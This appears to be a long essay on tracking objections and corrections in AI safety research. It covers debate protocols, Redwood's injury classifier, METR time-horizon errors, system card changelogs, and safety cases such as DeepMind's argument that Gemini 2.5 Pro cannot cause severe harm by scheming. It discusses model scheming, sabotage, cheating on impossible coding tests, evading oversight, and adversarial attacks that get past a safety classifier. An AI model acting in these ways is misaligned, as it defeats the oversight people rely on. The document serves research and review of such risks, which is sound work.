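The correction also affects one of Barnes's comments. She had understood the first definition to mean that an error in the conclusion must be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. The new definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ in each round. For the argument with 66 papers out of 99, ρ is about 4. For an argument in which every step must be right, ρ equals the number of steps, so her main point about such arguments still holds.

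In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. Alice states her subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that ρ is too high, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one. If Alice is lying, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another lie, so a debate with d rounds catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

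With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching her in one debate is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. The full argument, with 99 subclaims at each of three levels, would end in 970,299 claims.

Bob needs to know only how the argument is structured, not which subclaims are false. He therefore doesn't need to know what Alice knows, which answers Gurkenglas's question. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, while the 2025 guarantee held only on average. The same honest strategy works for Bob whatever Alice does.

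However, Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, something it can question but not look inside. For the 100-step argument, their formula implies that a judge must have people check at least 90 steps to be right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw. This is close to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that a judge can trust only arguments whose flaws random checks would find. Li and colleagues suggest two possible ways around the limit. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which resembles Barnes's hope about mathematicians, and the other is to find a different model of human judgement.

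Two other papers from 2026 could easily end up in the same record by mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that a judge needs to read very little of a debate, only 23 bits for a calculation with about a million elementary operations. But they assume all-powerful debaters, who would find any hidden flaw, so the result doesn't answer the objection. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, raise a different objection, which needs its own entry. Debaters usually have several ways to win, and by choosing among them they can pass on hidden information even when the judge reaches the right verdict.

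### The record

Because the 2020 post makes two objections with different fates, a register should list them separately.

| Question | A liar can win by hiding a flaw | A judge can't tell fragile true arguments from fragile false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim does it attack? | The honest debater has the advantage | Debate can confirm what the debaters know, however long the argument |
| In which version? | The 2018 rules and the revised rules of 2020 | The same, and prover-estimator debate |
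| Who raised it? | Barnes and Christiano, 2020, after earlier warnings by Irving and others | Barnes and Christiano, 2020; Barnes again, 2025 |
| How serious is it? | Defeats the main claim for debaters with limited computing power | Restricts the questions that debate can answer |
| Who must reply? | Nobody, though Irving and Brown-Cohen have | Nobody, though Irving and Brown-Cohen have |
| What was the reply? | Write out every step (2023); estimate probabilities (2025, corrected 2026); make weighted random checks (2026) | Reject both kinds (2025); proof that black-box protocols can't do much better (2026) |
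| What is the status now? | Narrowed: "under new rules, with reliable human judgement and enough repeated debates" | Conceded for these protocols; open for others |

Barnes, Irving and Brown-Cohen haven't agreed to these statuses. "Conceded" seems fair for the second objection because Brown-Cohen co-wrote both the paper that acknowledges the limitation and the one that proves it. The proof doesn't show how many important questions have only fragile arguments, and leaving that box blank in the safety case is still the most honest answer.

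Someone who reads only the 2018 paper would think that an honest debater can always point to the flaw in an opponent's argument, and would not learn that people later tried this and failed.

The 2025 paper describes the objection and cites Barnes, so its readers are better informed. Its title could still mislead them into thinking the whole problem is solved, although the text makes clear that it isn't. They also wouldn't see Barnes's reply, which exists only in the comments on the forum post. Anyone who saved a copy in June 2025 has a version with an error in the main theorem and no note about it.

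## Checking whether a published result has been corrected

The error in the debate theorem stood for about 13 months before three researchers fixed it in a new version of the paper. Anyone who relies on a published result, or on an objection to one, needs to know whether it has also been corrected. Corrections take several forms, some much easier to miss than others.

| Form of correction | What a reader of the original sees |
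|---|---|
| New version on arXiv | The newest version at the paper's usual address, but nothing in a saved copy |
| Note at the top of a blog post | The note, unless they are reading a copy on another site |
| Follow-up paper or post | Nothing, unless someone adds a link to the original |
| Withdrawal from arXiv | A notice at the usual address, though earlier versions stay available |
| Changelog | A list of changes, but only in copies made after the change |
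| Journal's correction notice | A link from the article to the notice |

An arXiv page gives the date of every version, but authors don't have to say what they changed, so a reader may have to compare two PDFs. Journals are stricter. The Royal Society explains in *Correcting the literature* that each of its notices describes the error in context and has its own DOI, a permanent identifier that lets indexing services link the notice to the article.

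### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a model extremely reliable at one simple task. A language model added a sentence to a short story, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any sentence in which someone got hurt. The researchers used adversarial training, in which people searched for injuries the classifier missed and the researchers then trained it on those examples. They hoped similar methods could one day stop an AI system from ever doing something catastrophic.

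The classifier was already good at ordinary cases. With a strict threshold, it missed an injury about 0.003% of the time before adversarial training and 0.002% after, and the uncertainty was too large to call this an improvement. Contractors using a special rewriting tool took 13 minutes to find a failure before the training and 26 minutes after. In its blog post, Redwood presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of a model that only pretends to be aligned.

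Readers questioned this in the comments. One pointed out that the training had only doubled the effort of finding a failure. A member of the team replied that the post should have addressed this, and that they had hoped for more. Another reader objected to a comparison in which the rewriting tool found failures with about 1,000 times less effort than testing random examples. A fair test would compare people who had the tool with people who didn't. Redwood later ran that test and found that the tool made contractors about twice as fast.

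In September 2022, about four months after the first post, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz) published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. In it, the team said it regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". One member had needed only about 40 minutes to write a graphic death scene that the classifier scored as 99.9% likely to be free of injuries. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples.

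Redwood put a note at the top of the original post linking to the new one, and marked a section whose claims it no longer fully stood by. It also added the fairer comparison to an updated version of the paper. This correction is about as visible as one can be, but it took readers' questions and several more months of work.

Redwood corrected its interpretation of the 13- and 26-minute figures but not the figures themselves, so someone who checked only the numbers would miss the correction. The team didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because its own choices during training could explain the poor results. On the definitions used here, Redwood conceded the objection that its classifier wasn't robust, but the broader objection that adversarial training can't produce such reliability is still open.

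### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model would complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the calculation.

METR tests each model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t is

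p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon also follows from this curve. If β is 1, it is a quarter of h, and if β is ½, it is only a sixteenth.

The fitting procedure was supposed to choose the h and β that made the observed results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models, lower those of the weakest, and lower the 80% horizons of nearly all of them. The mistake had apparently been there since METR introduced the measure in March 2025.

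METR fixed the mistake on March 3, 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published 11 days earlier, fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR published its explanation on March 20 without naming who had found the mistake.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the current results, shows the corrected figures. A dated list at the bottom mentions the correction in one line, without giving the old values. People who read the old figure elsewhere are less likely to learn of the correction. For example, Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* gives the old figure of 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The correction is small compared with that interval.

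METR also analysed the data in other ways. Excluding publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, and allowing for errors in the human completion times might cut it by 25–40%. METR regards these as reasonable alternatives and did not change the official figure. A list of corrections therefore won't include them, although either would change the result more than the mistake did.

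Objections can also be wrong and later corrected. A forum post called *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* listed three problems with METR's work. The third was that METR hadn't tested the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, but a commenter pointed out that METR had tested both and found no difference. The post now has a note beside the third problem admitting the mistake, and a link at the top to a reply from someone at METR. Anyone who copied the third objection into a register before the note was added would have recorded a false one.

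### Changelogs in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model. Anthropic puts a changelog on the second page of its cards.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, reported the wrong results for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test that gives a model programming tasks with no honest solution and counts how often it cheats. Anthropic published the correct results on August 5 in the *Claude 4.1 System Card* but didn't correct the original card until September 2. For those four weeks the two cards disagreed, and readers of the original couldn't tell from it that the results were wrong.

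Other corrections were faster. On November 24, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model had stated that the company trained only on the public training puzzles, but the training data also included the public test puzzles. Anthropic replaced the public test scores in the card's chart with scores on puzzles the model had not trained on. Six days passed before Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone trying to repeat that test would need to know about the change.

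Two copies of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 are online at different addresses. In one, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the changelog ends on February 10, 2026. The other copy's changelog has a later entry in which Anthropic lowers two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, because some answers had come from unintended solutions. The change is small, 0.24 percentage points for each score, but a reader with the first copy could reasonably assume that its changelog is complete. A changelog also omits anything the company has told only its outside reviewers.

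### A conference track for refutations

If the original authors don't correct a mistake, someone else has to publish the correction. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI gave a formula for best-of-n, a method in which a model writes n answers and a second model picks the best. The formula was supposed to give the KL divergence, a measure of how far the picked answers differ from the model's usual ones, as

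log n − (n − 1)/n.

Later papers, starting in 2024, showed that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose a model always writes the same answer. Picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives log 4 − ¾, or about 0.64. Other researchers had meanwhile used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for a reward model's score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that they knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct values would change those results.

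Some researchers propose that machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Most AI research appears at conferences, which generally have no way to attach an erratum to a paper and can't force its authors to withdraw it. Critics can post on social media or publish in smaller venues, but few people may notice, and one published critique has 2% as many citations as its target. Some critiques never become papers. One researcher found that a much-discussed training method had beaten a badly tuned competitor, but he left the finding on Twitter because he thought a paper about it would earn no credit.

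The track would have its own reviewing standards. Reviewers would check that the criticized authors knew of the objection and had a chance to respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues want "critiques" in the name because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. They cite, for example, papers that predicted AI models would deteriorate as they trained on earlier models' output. The prediction followed from the assumption that each new model would train only on the previous one's output. When other researchers also kept the real data, the deterioration mostly disappeared.

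Sceptics could object that conferences already accept important refutations, and have even given one an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised, or connected with the people who did it. A second objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, so they would require critiques to be rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant. A third is that refutations can be wrong. In one case, critics announced that a defence against adversarial attacks didn't work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

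The track's proponents acknowledge that their case rests partly on anecdotes, but it is hard to dispute that there is no official way to correct a conference paper. Requiring critiques to be significant would keep the track from filling up with trivia. It would also exclude most ordinary errata, such as a wrong number in a table, so conferences would still need somewhere to publish those.

The track would help less with research agendas, many of which never appear at a conference. Some agendas also make claims too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that the inventors of a privacy method called it private without defining "private", so nobody could prove they had broken it.

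### What conferences and journals have done since

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues as a position paper in 2025. It hasn't created the track they asked for, but it has adopted a similar one. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is now an official track. Failed attempts to reproduce a result are as welcome as successful ones, and so are studies of whether a result holds in new settings.

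NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to papers about work published in top conferences and journals since 2025, which rules out the 2020 formula and any alignment work that appeared only on a forum. A separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, has to accept each paper first, and the papers don't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS also doesn't promise in the call that the criticized paper will link to the criticism.

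Alignment researchers are starting the Alignment Journal, which explicitly asks for counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are among its advisers. In 2026, the journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

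Each article in the Alignment Journal will come with a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer describes its strengths, weaknesses and caveats. The organisers tried this at a 2025 conference, where the reviewer of a paper on decision theory, for example, warned readers that its theorems relied on strong assumptions. This puts an objection where every reader will see it. However, the journal plans to let authors withdraw a paper if they can't accept the reviewer's wording, and then neither the paper nor the objection would appear.

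The Alignment Journal will probably not take many corrections like Redwood's or METR's, because it wants claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset. It also tends to reject essays about agendas unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Its articles will be permanent and unchanging, but its announced plans don't include a policy on errata.

### The errata list for internet standards

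RFCs are just as permanent, so corrections to them go on a separate public list. The report form described in the RFC Editor's *How to Verify RFC Errata* puts the corrected text beside the original, so a reader can see what would change. The table shows how the four statuses might apply if the Approval Training paper were an RFC.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Nobody has verified the report yet | A reader writes that raters agreed on 71% of answers, not 91% |
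| Verified | The report is correct, and readers should use it | A reviewer checks the data and confirms the 71% |
| Held for Document Update | The correction isn't necessary, but a future revision should consider it | The paper describes the choice of raters unclearly |
| Rejected | The report is wrong or redundant, or asks for too large a change | A critic wants to replace ratings with another training method |

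The last example shows that a report can be marked "rejected" even if the critic is completely right. Under the rules of the IESG (2021), the group that oversees the main series of internet standards, a significant change belongs in a new RFC, so reviewers reject an erratum that proposes one. For an alignment paper, a register would need to keep such a report as an objection to the agenda after rejecting it as an erratum.

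The IESG's area directors, who are each responsible for a technical field, must review the reports the RFC Editor can't handle or delegate the review. A journal's editors could take on that duty for alignment papers.

The RFC Editor lists errata in a sidebar on each RFC's web page but doesn't insert them into the text, PDF or XML files. Someone who downloads one of those files gets the original mistakes, just like someone with an old PDF of a system card.

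Reports can also wait a long time. In *Updated IESG Statement*, a mailing-list thread from May 2021, Brian Carpenter pointed to three unprocessed reports on a single RFC, some up to four years old. Another participant, who signed as Bob, noticed that the statuses didn't suit a report that identifies a real problem but proposes a bad fix. Marking it "verified" would mean endorsing the fix, and marking it "rejected" would mean dismissing the problem. Bob suggested that reviewers should be able to accept one without the other. A critic of an alignment theorem could easily find a real hole in the proof but suggest a repair that doesn't work.

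## Finding the gaps in a safety case

In a safety case, the authors can attach each objection to the step it challenges, so that anyone who reads the argument also sees the objections. Publishers, by contrast, usually keep corrections separate from the work they correct.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and health services have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies.

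### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the company selling the approval-trained homework helper wants to show that it is safe for children. Its safety case might start like this.

| Label | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The helper rarely gives children false answers | None directly, because it follows from the rest |
| C1.1 | It rarely gives false answers to a set of test questions | Teachers checked 2,000 answers |
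| C1.2 | Children ask questions like the test questions | A survey in three schools |
| Side claim | Nothing else could make C1 false | None yet |

C1 is the top-level claim. Arguments give the reasons that connect the parts, such as why the teachers' checks support C1.1 or why the three lower statements establish C1. *Assurance 2.0*, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, calls for the step up to C1 to be deductive, meaning that C1 must be true if all three lower statements are true. This is why the case needs the side claim. If the company can't support the side claim yet, it can leave the claim in without evidence as a reminder of the gap in the argument.

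Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One popular measure of this is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)),

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose adults would give the helper high ratings 90% of the time if it answered children well, and 80% of the time if it answered them badly. The measure is then 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, so high ratings from adults are nearly worthless as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on these probabilities in most cases, but they think it helps to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

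### What it takes to close a defeater

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists three perspectives for assessing an Assurance 2.0 case: positive, negative and residual doubts. The positive perspective involves checking whether the argument holds together, and the negative one involves looking for defeaters.

A teacher might point out that children ask vaguer questions than the ones in the test. This is a defeater for C1.2, and might be labelled D1.2-1 as the first defeater on that claim. The company can close it by showing that it isn't really a defeater, perhaps by testing the helper on vague questions and finding no extra errors. It can also change the helper so that it asks what the child means, or change the safety case by limiting C1 to questions copied from a textbook. Under the definitions used here, limiting the claim counts as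 narrowing the objection, not answering it.

If none of this resolves the doubt, the company may examine it and consciously accept it, which makes it a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible if its authors have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. A case can meet this standard with residual doubts, but not with a known doubt that nobody has made a decision about.

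Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked at seven components of a template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had 50 copies of a small language model estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters would hold up. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%. A small model's guesses aren't strong evidence, but the researchers wanted them mainly to decide which defeaters to tackle first. They leave open whether closing a defeater should increase confidence in the case or only restore it to what it was before anyone thought of the defeater.

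### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend). Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues assessed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

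Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. METR had more contact with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Two of them then went through the argument step by step, taking one branch each and criticizing each other's work. At the end, the team went back to the doubts from the first reading and found a few significant ones that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind presented its argument as being about the model's inability, although the argument partly relied on human oversight to keep the model under control.

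As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two branches.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both stealth as good as that of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

### Lacking one ability or lacking both

Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth, and A that it has the awareness. DeepMind's argument is then:

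- H → (S ∧ A): harm requires both.
- ¬S ∨ ¬A: the model lacks at least one.
- Therefore ¬H: the model can't cause severe harm.

The argument is valid, but the reviewers dispute its first line. They argue that a stealthy model without situational awareness could still cause harm, because someone else might give it the information it needs (D1.1-1). A model with situational awareness but no stealth could also cause harm, for example if the people around it approved of its actions (D1.1-2). If they are right, the first line has to become H → (S ∨ A), and DeepMind can conclude ¬H only by showing ¬S ∧ ¬A, meaning that the model lacks both.

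| Stealth? | Awareness? | Safe if harm requires both? | Safe if either is enough for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

The change would matter even if DeepMind's tests were good. Suppose they justified 95% confidence that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 95% confidence that it lacks awareness. The chance that it lacks at least one would be 99.75%, but the chance that it lacks both would be only about 90%.

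The reviewers recommend rewriting the argument so that it has to show both. This would deal with D1.1-1 and D1.1-2, but it wouldn't cover every kind of harm they describe. For instance, an employee might carelessly give a model too much access, which could lead to a serious accident even if the model had neither ability.

DeepMind could exclude such accidents by narrowing its top-level claim to scheming, as the reviewers also recommend in D1-1. The claim states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" and doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers understood that this broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Narrowing the claim would also weaken D1.1-2, since a model that acts openly isn't scheming. Because closing one defeater can change the status of another, a record should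 link them.

### Two accidents and twenty defeaters

DeepMind's argument that an AI would need so much stealth rests on the premise that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers give two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

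The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as written, but Knight Capital's losses were too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition. The reviewers found no threshold for severe harm in DeepMind's case, so they set their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could reply that an employee who wanted to cause such a failure would still have to hide the intention. In Lakatos's terms, the outage is only a local counterexample, because it refutes a premise without showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm.

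The evidence for the second branch also had gaps. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task. The reviewers considered the model's failures moderate evidence that it couldn't reliably do what the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked situational awareness. A model that was merely bad at using tools might also have failed the tests.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten as already named by DeepMind. DeepMind had acknowledged, for example, that companies might oversee AI less strictly than people, that its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that it had compared the model with very few people. It called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean DeepMind had accepted them as residual risks, and objected that it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they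 were acceptable. By the standards of Assurance 2.0, these ten defeaters are still open. The review doesn't include a reply from DeepMind to the other ten, so they should stay open too unless DeepMind has answered them elsewhere.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision. If it was only research, some of their complaints matter less, such as the lack of a hazard log (the list of dangers that safety engineers keep). They also faulted DeepMind for departing from guidance that Bloomfield helped write, which discourages arguments that need only one of two claims to be true. But anyone can check their objection to the first of DeepMind's two claims without accepting that guidance.

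### The defeater table from August 2026

Four months later, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case. They imagined a company called RobotCorp that wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots, which work alongside people in factories and laboratories.

DeepMind's case was of limited use to RobotCorp. A main reason was that it assumed Google's oversight was in place, but customers get the model without it. The reviewers had raised this doubt in April but hadn't developed it. RobotCorp also considers any death or any loss above $10 million unacceptable, while the reviewers had taken "severe harm" to start at $1 billion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore added two arguments, one about checking the AI's code and one about physical limits on the robots.

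They list 18 defeaters to the new case in a table with six columns. These are three of the rows, slightly shortened.

| No. | Category | Target | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control | Oversight works as well on AI as on people | This lacked evidence | Superseded | Low |
| 6 | Inability | "Basic situational awareness" | The term isn't precise enough to test | Open | Moderate |
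| 17 | Structural | All residual risks have been identified | Using the AI may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High, but more evidence can't solve it |

The table's "structural" category contains three defeaters, which concern elements such as the assumptions behind the top-level claim. One defeater's severity is also listed as "structural", but the meaning there is less clear. Of the others, six are rated high in severity, ten moderate and one low, sometimes with a qualification.

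The table gives 13 defeaters a status that begins with "open". Four others are unresolved but worded differently, such as "addressed, unresolved", and one is superseded. None is marked as answered. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, and doesn't mean the case will fail.

Neither the April list nor the August table answers all seven questions that a useful record should.

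| Question | April list | August table |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim does it attack? | Number in the label | Target |
| In which version? | Fourth version of DeepMind's paper, for the whole list | Not given |
| Who raised it? | Only whether DeepMind had already named it | Not given |
| How serious is it? | Not given | Severity |
| Who must reply? | Not given | Not given |
| What was the reply? | Fixes that the reviewers suggest | Sometimes a few words under status or severity |
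| What is the status now? | Not given for each defeater | Status |

The August table's main weakness is that it doesn't give the origin of each defeater. For example, defeater 14 is that DeepMind's comparisons with people were noisy. DeepMind had raised this itself, but a reader can learn that only from the April list, where the same defeater is numbered D1.2.1.2-2. A smaller fault in the April list is that its numbering skips D1.1.2-1 and D1.2.2-1, so a reader might wonder whether the reviewers closed two defeaters, merged them with others or miscounted.

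A second table in the August paper records replies better. It covers ten defeaters about oversight and gives a reason for each decision. Four are "cancelled" because they attack the assumption that human reviewers can outperform the AI, which RobotCorp's case no longer makes. Under the definitions used here, those four are moot. The assumption, which RobotCorp inherited from DeepMind, is still in the text but marked as withdrawn, so readers can see what the critics were attacking.

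Three more defeaters are "deferred" to a later passage, which answers them. One is that the model might change during the three months the case covers. The answer is that after any change, the AI may propose code but must pass the tests again before adding any to the product. The record states this condition, which narrows the claim. The ten defeaters have no numbers, so it is hard to match them to the 18 in the main table.

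Eleven of those 18 defeaters concern the inability argument that RobotCorp took from DeepMind. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues plan to remove this argument in a future version. The 11 defeaters will then no longer apply to RobotCorp, but anyone who revives the argument will need them.

### Who looks for the defeaters

A company that writes a safety case for its own product usually hopes to show that the product is safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that this can lead to confirmation bias. A developer might, for example, choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. They propose letting the developers argue for safety as strongly as they can, like defence lawyers, and having other people argue against them. The first challengers would come from the team itself, the next from elsewhere in the company and the last from outside. In support, the researchers cite an external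 review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch a missile by accident.

One example doesn't show that the biases on the two sides will cancel out. The reviewers of DeepMind's case set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy. This may be why they presented Knight Capital as a clear case of severe harm, although its loss was less than half their own threshold. Nobody had the role of deciding between DeepMind and its reviewers, the way a judge decides between lawyers in court.

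A list of defeaters can be biased too. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people writing a safety case leave out serious defeaters or concentrate on minor ones to make the case look robust. They also found that several defeaters in the literature were so vague that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The number of closed defeaters is therefore a poor measure of safety. Gohar and colleagues recommend giving a reason for every dismissal, which at least lets an outsider check whether the closed defeaters were worth raising.

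### The case for older methods

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without much of the practice behind it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that bird-strike testing is only one step. People who write safety cases for AI tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system.

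They also criticize safety cases that attach evidence directly to a claim without an argument explaining how the evidence supports it. Their example is the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, from the template that Barrett, Fox and colleagues studied. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found the same fault in it.

Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already believes, if the company doesn't pay attention to risk throughout development. They discuss a similar criticism from Greenblatt, a researcher who argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. They answer that an established safety case is supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to the version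 AI researchers have adopted.

They are right about timing, at least for records. If a company publishes a list of defeaters with a finished model and never updates it, readers can't tell which ones still apply to the next model. DeepMind extended its case to "immediate successors" within four months, but the reviewers objected that it hadn't tied this limit to anything measurable. They also pointed out that DeepMind's case depends on the model having little situational awareness, which AI developers are trying to improve because it makes models more useful.

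The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Engineers can often explain which part of an engine prevents a certain failure, and test that part. Nobody can yet do this for a language model's goals, so documenting every stage of its training might make the safety case much longer without making the evidence much better. But the reviewers of DeepMind's case don't think testing the finished model is enough. They write that when a failure could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show that its probability is around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside.

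RobotCorp's solution was to rely less on what the model couldn't do. Physical limits on the robots would apply regardless of what code the AI wrote, and several independent tools would check the code before anyone used it. This is closer to the engineering that Feakins and colleagues recommend, but it is unfinished. In the argument about checking code, every item of evidence is still marked "to be gathered".

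## Following reviewers' issues through a laboratory's risk reports

METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons, works more closely with Anthropic than DeepMind's reviewers did with DeepMind, so its reviews include more replies. Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks from its own models in risk reports. METR reads them, asks questions and publishes its objections, which it calls issues. METR published at least five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, so a reader can check whether an objection reappears in later ones.

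### How METR grades an issue

METR sorts the issues it raises into two kinds. Issues of analytical rigour are about whether Anthropic's reasoning supports a claim. Issues of adequacy of information are about whether Anthropic has presented its evidence clearly, or could easily have supplied more.

Each issue also has a severity. A **minor** issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A **significant** issue raises real doubt about a claim or part of one, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A **critical** issue probably does affect the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews. METR also rates how much it agrees with each of the report's main claims.

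Since 2026 METR has also used the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" for an objection it dropped after Anthropic told it something that isn't in the risk report.

Most entries quote the sentence METR objects to, so it is clear what the issue is. But the issues have no numbers, unlike the defeaters in DeepMind's case, so anyone following an issue from one review to the next has to match the wording by hand.

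### The pilot report

In its first report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received a draft on August 20, 2025 and the last version on October 26, and both organisations revised their documents several times in between.

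An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, and some of these 12 are new. METR doesn't identify the issues it dropped, so readers can tell that Anthropic dealt with many of the original objections but not which ones.

As part of its review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR can't publish Anthropic's answers. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but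 by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

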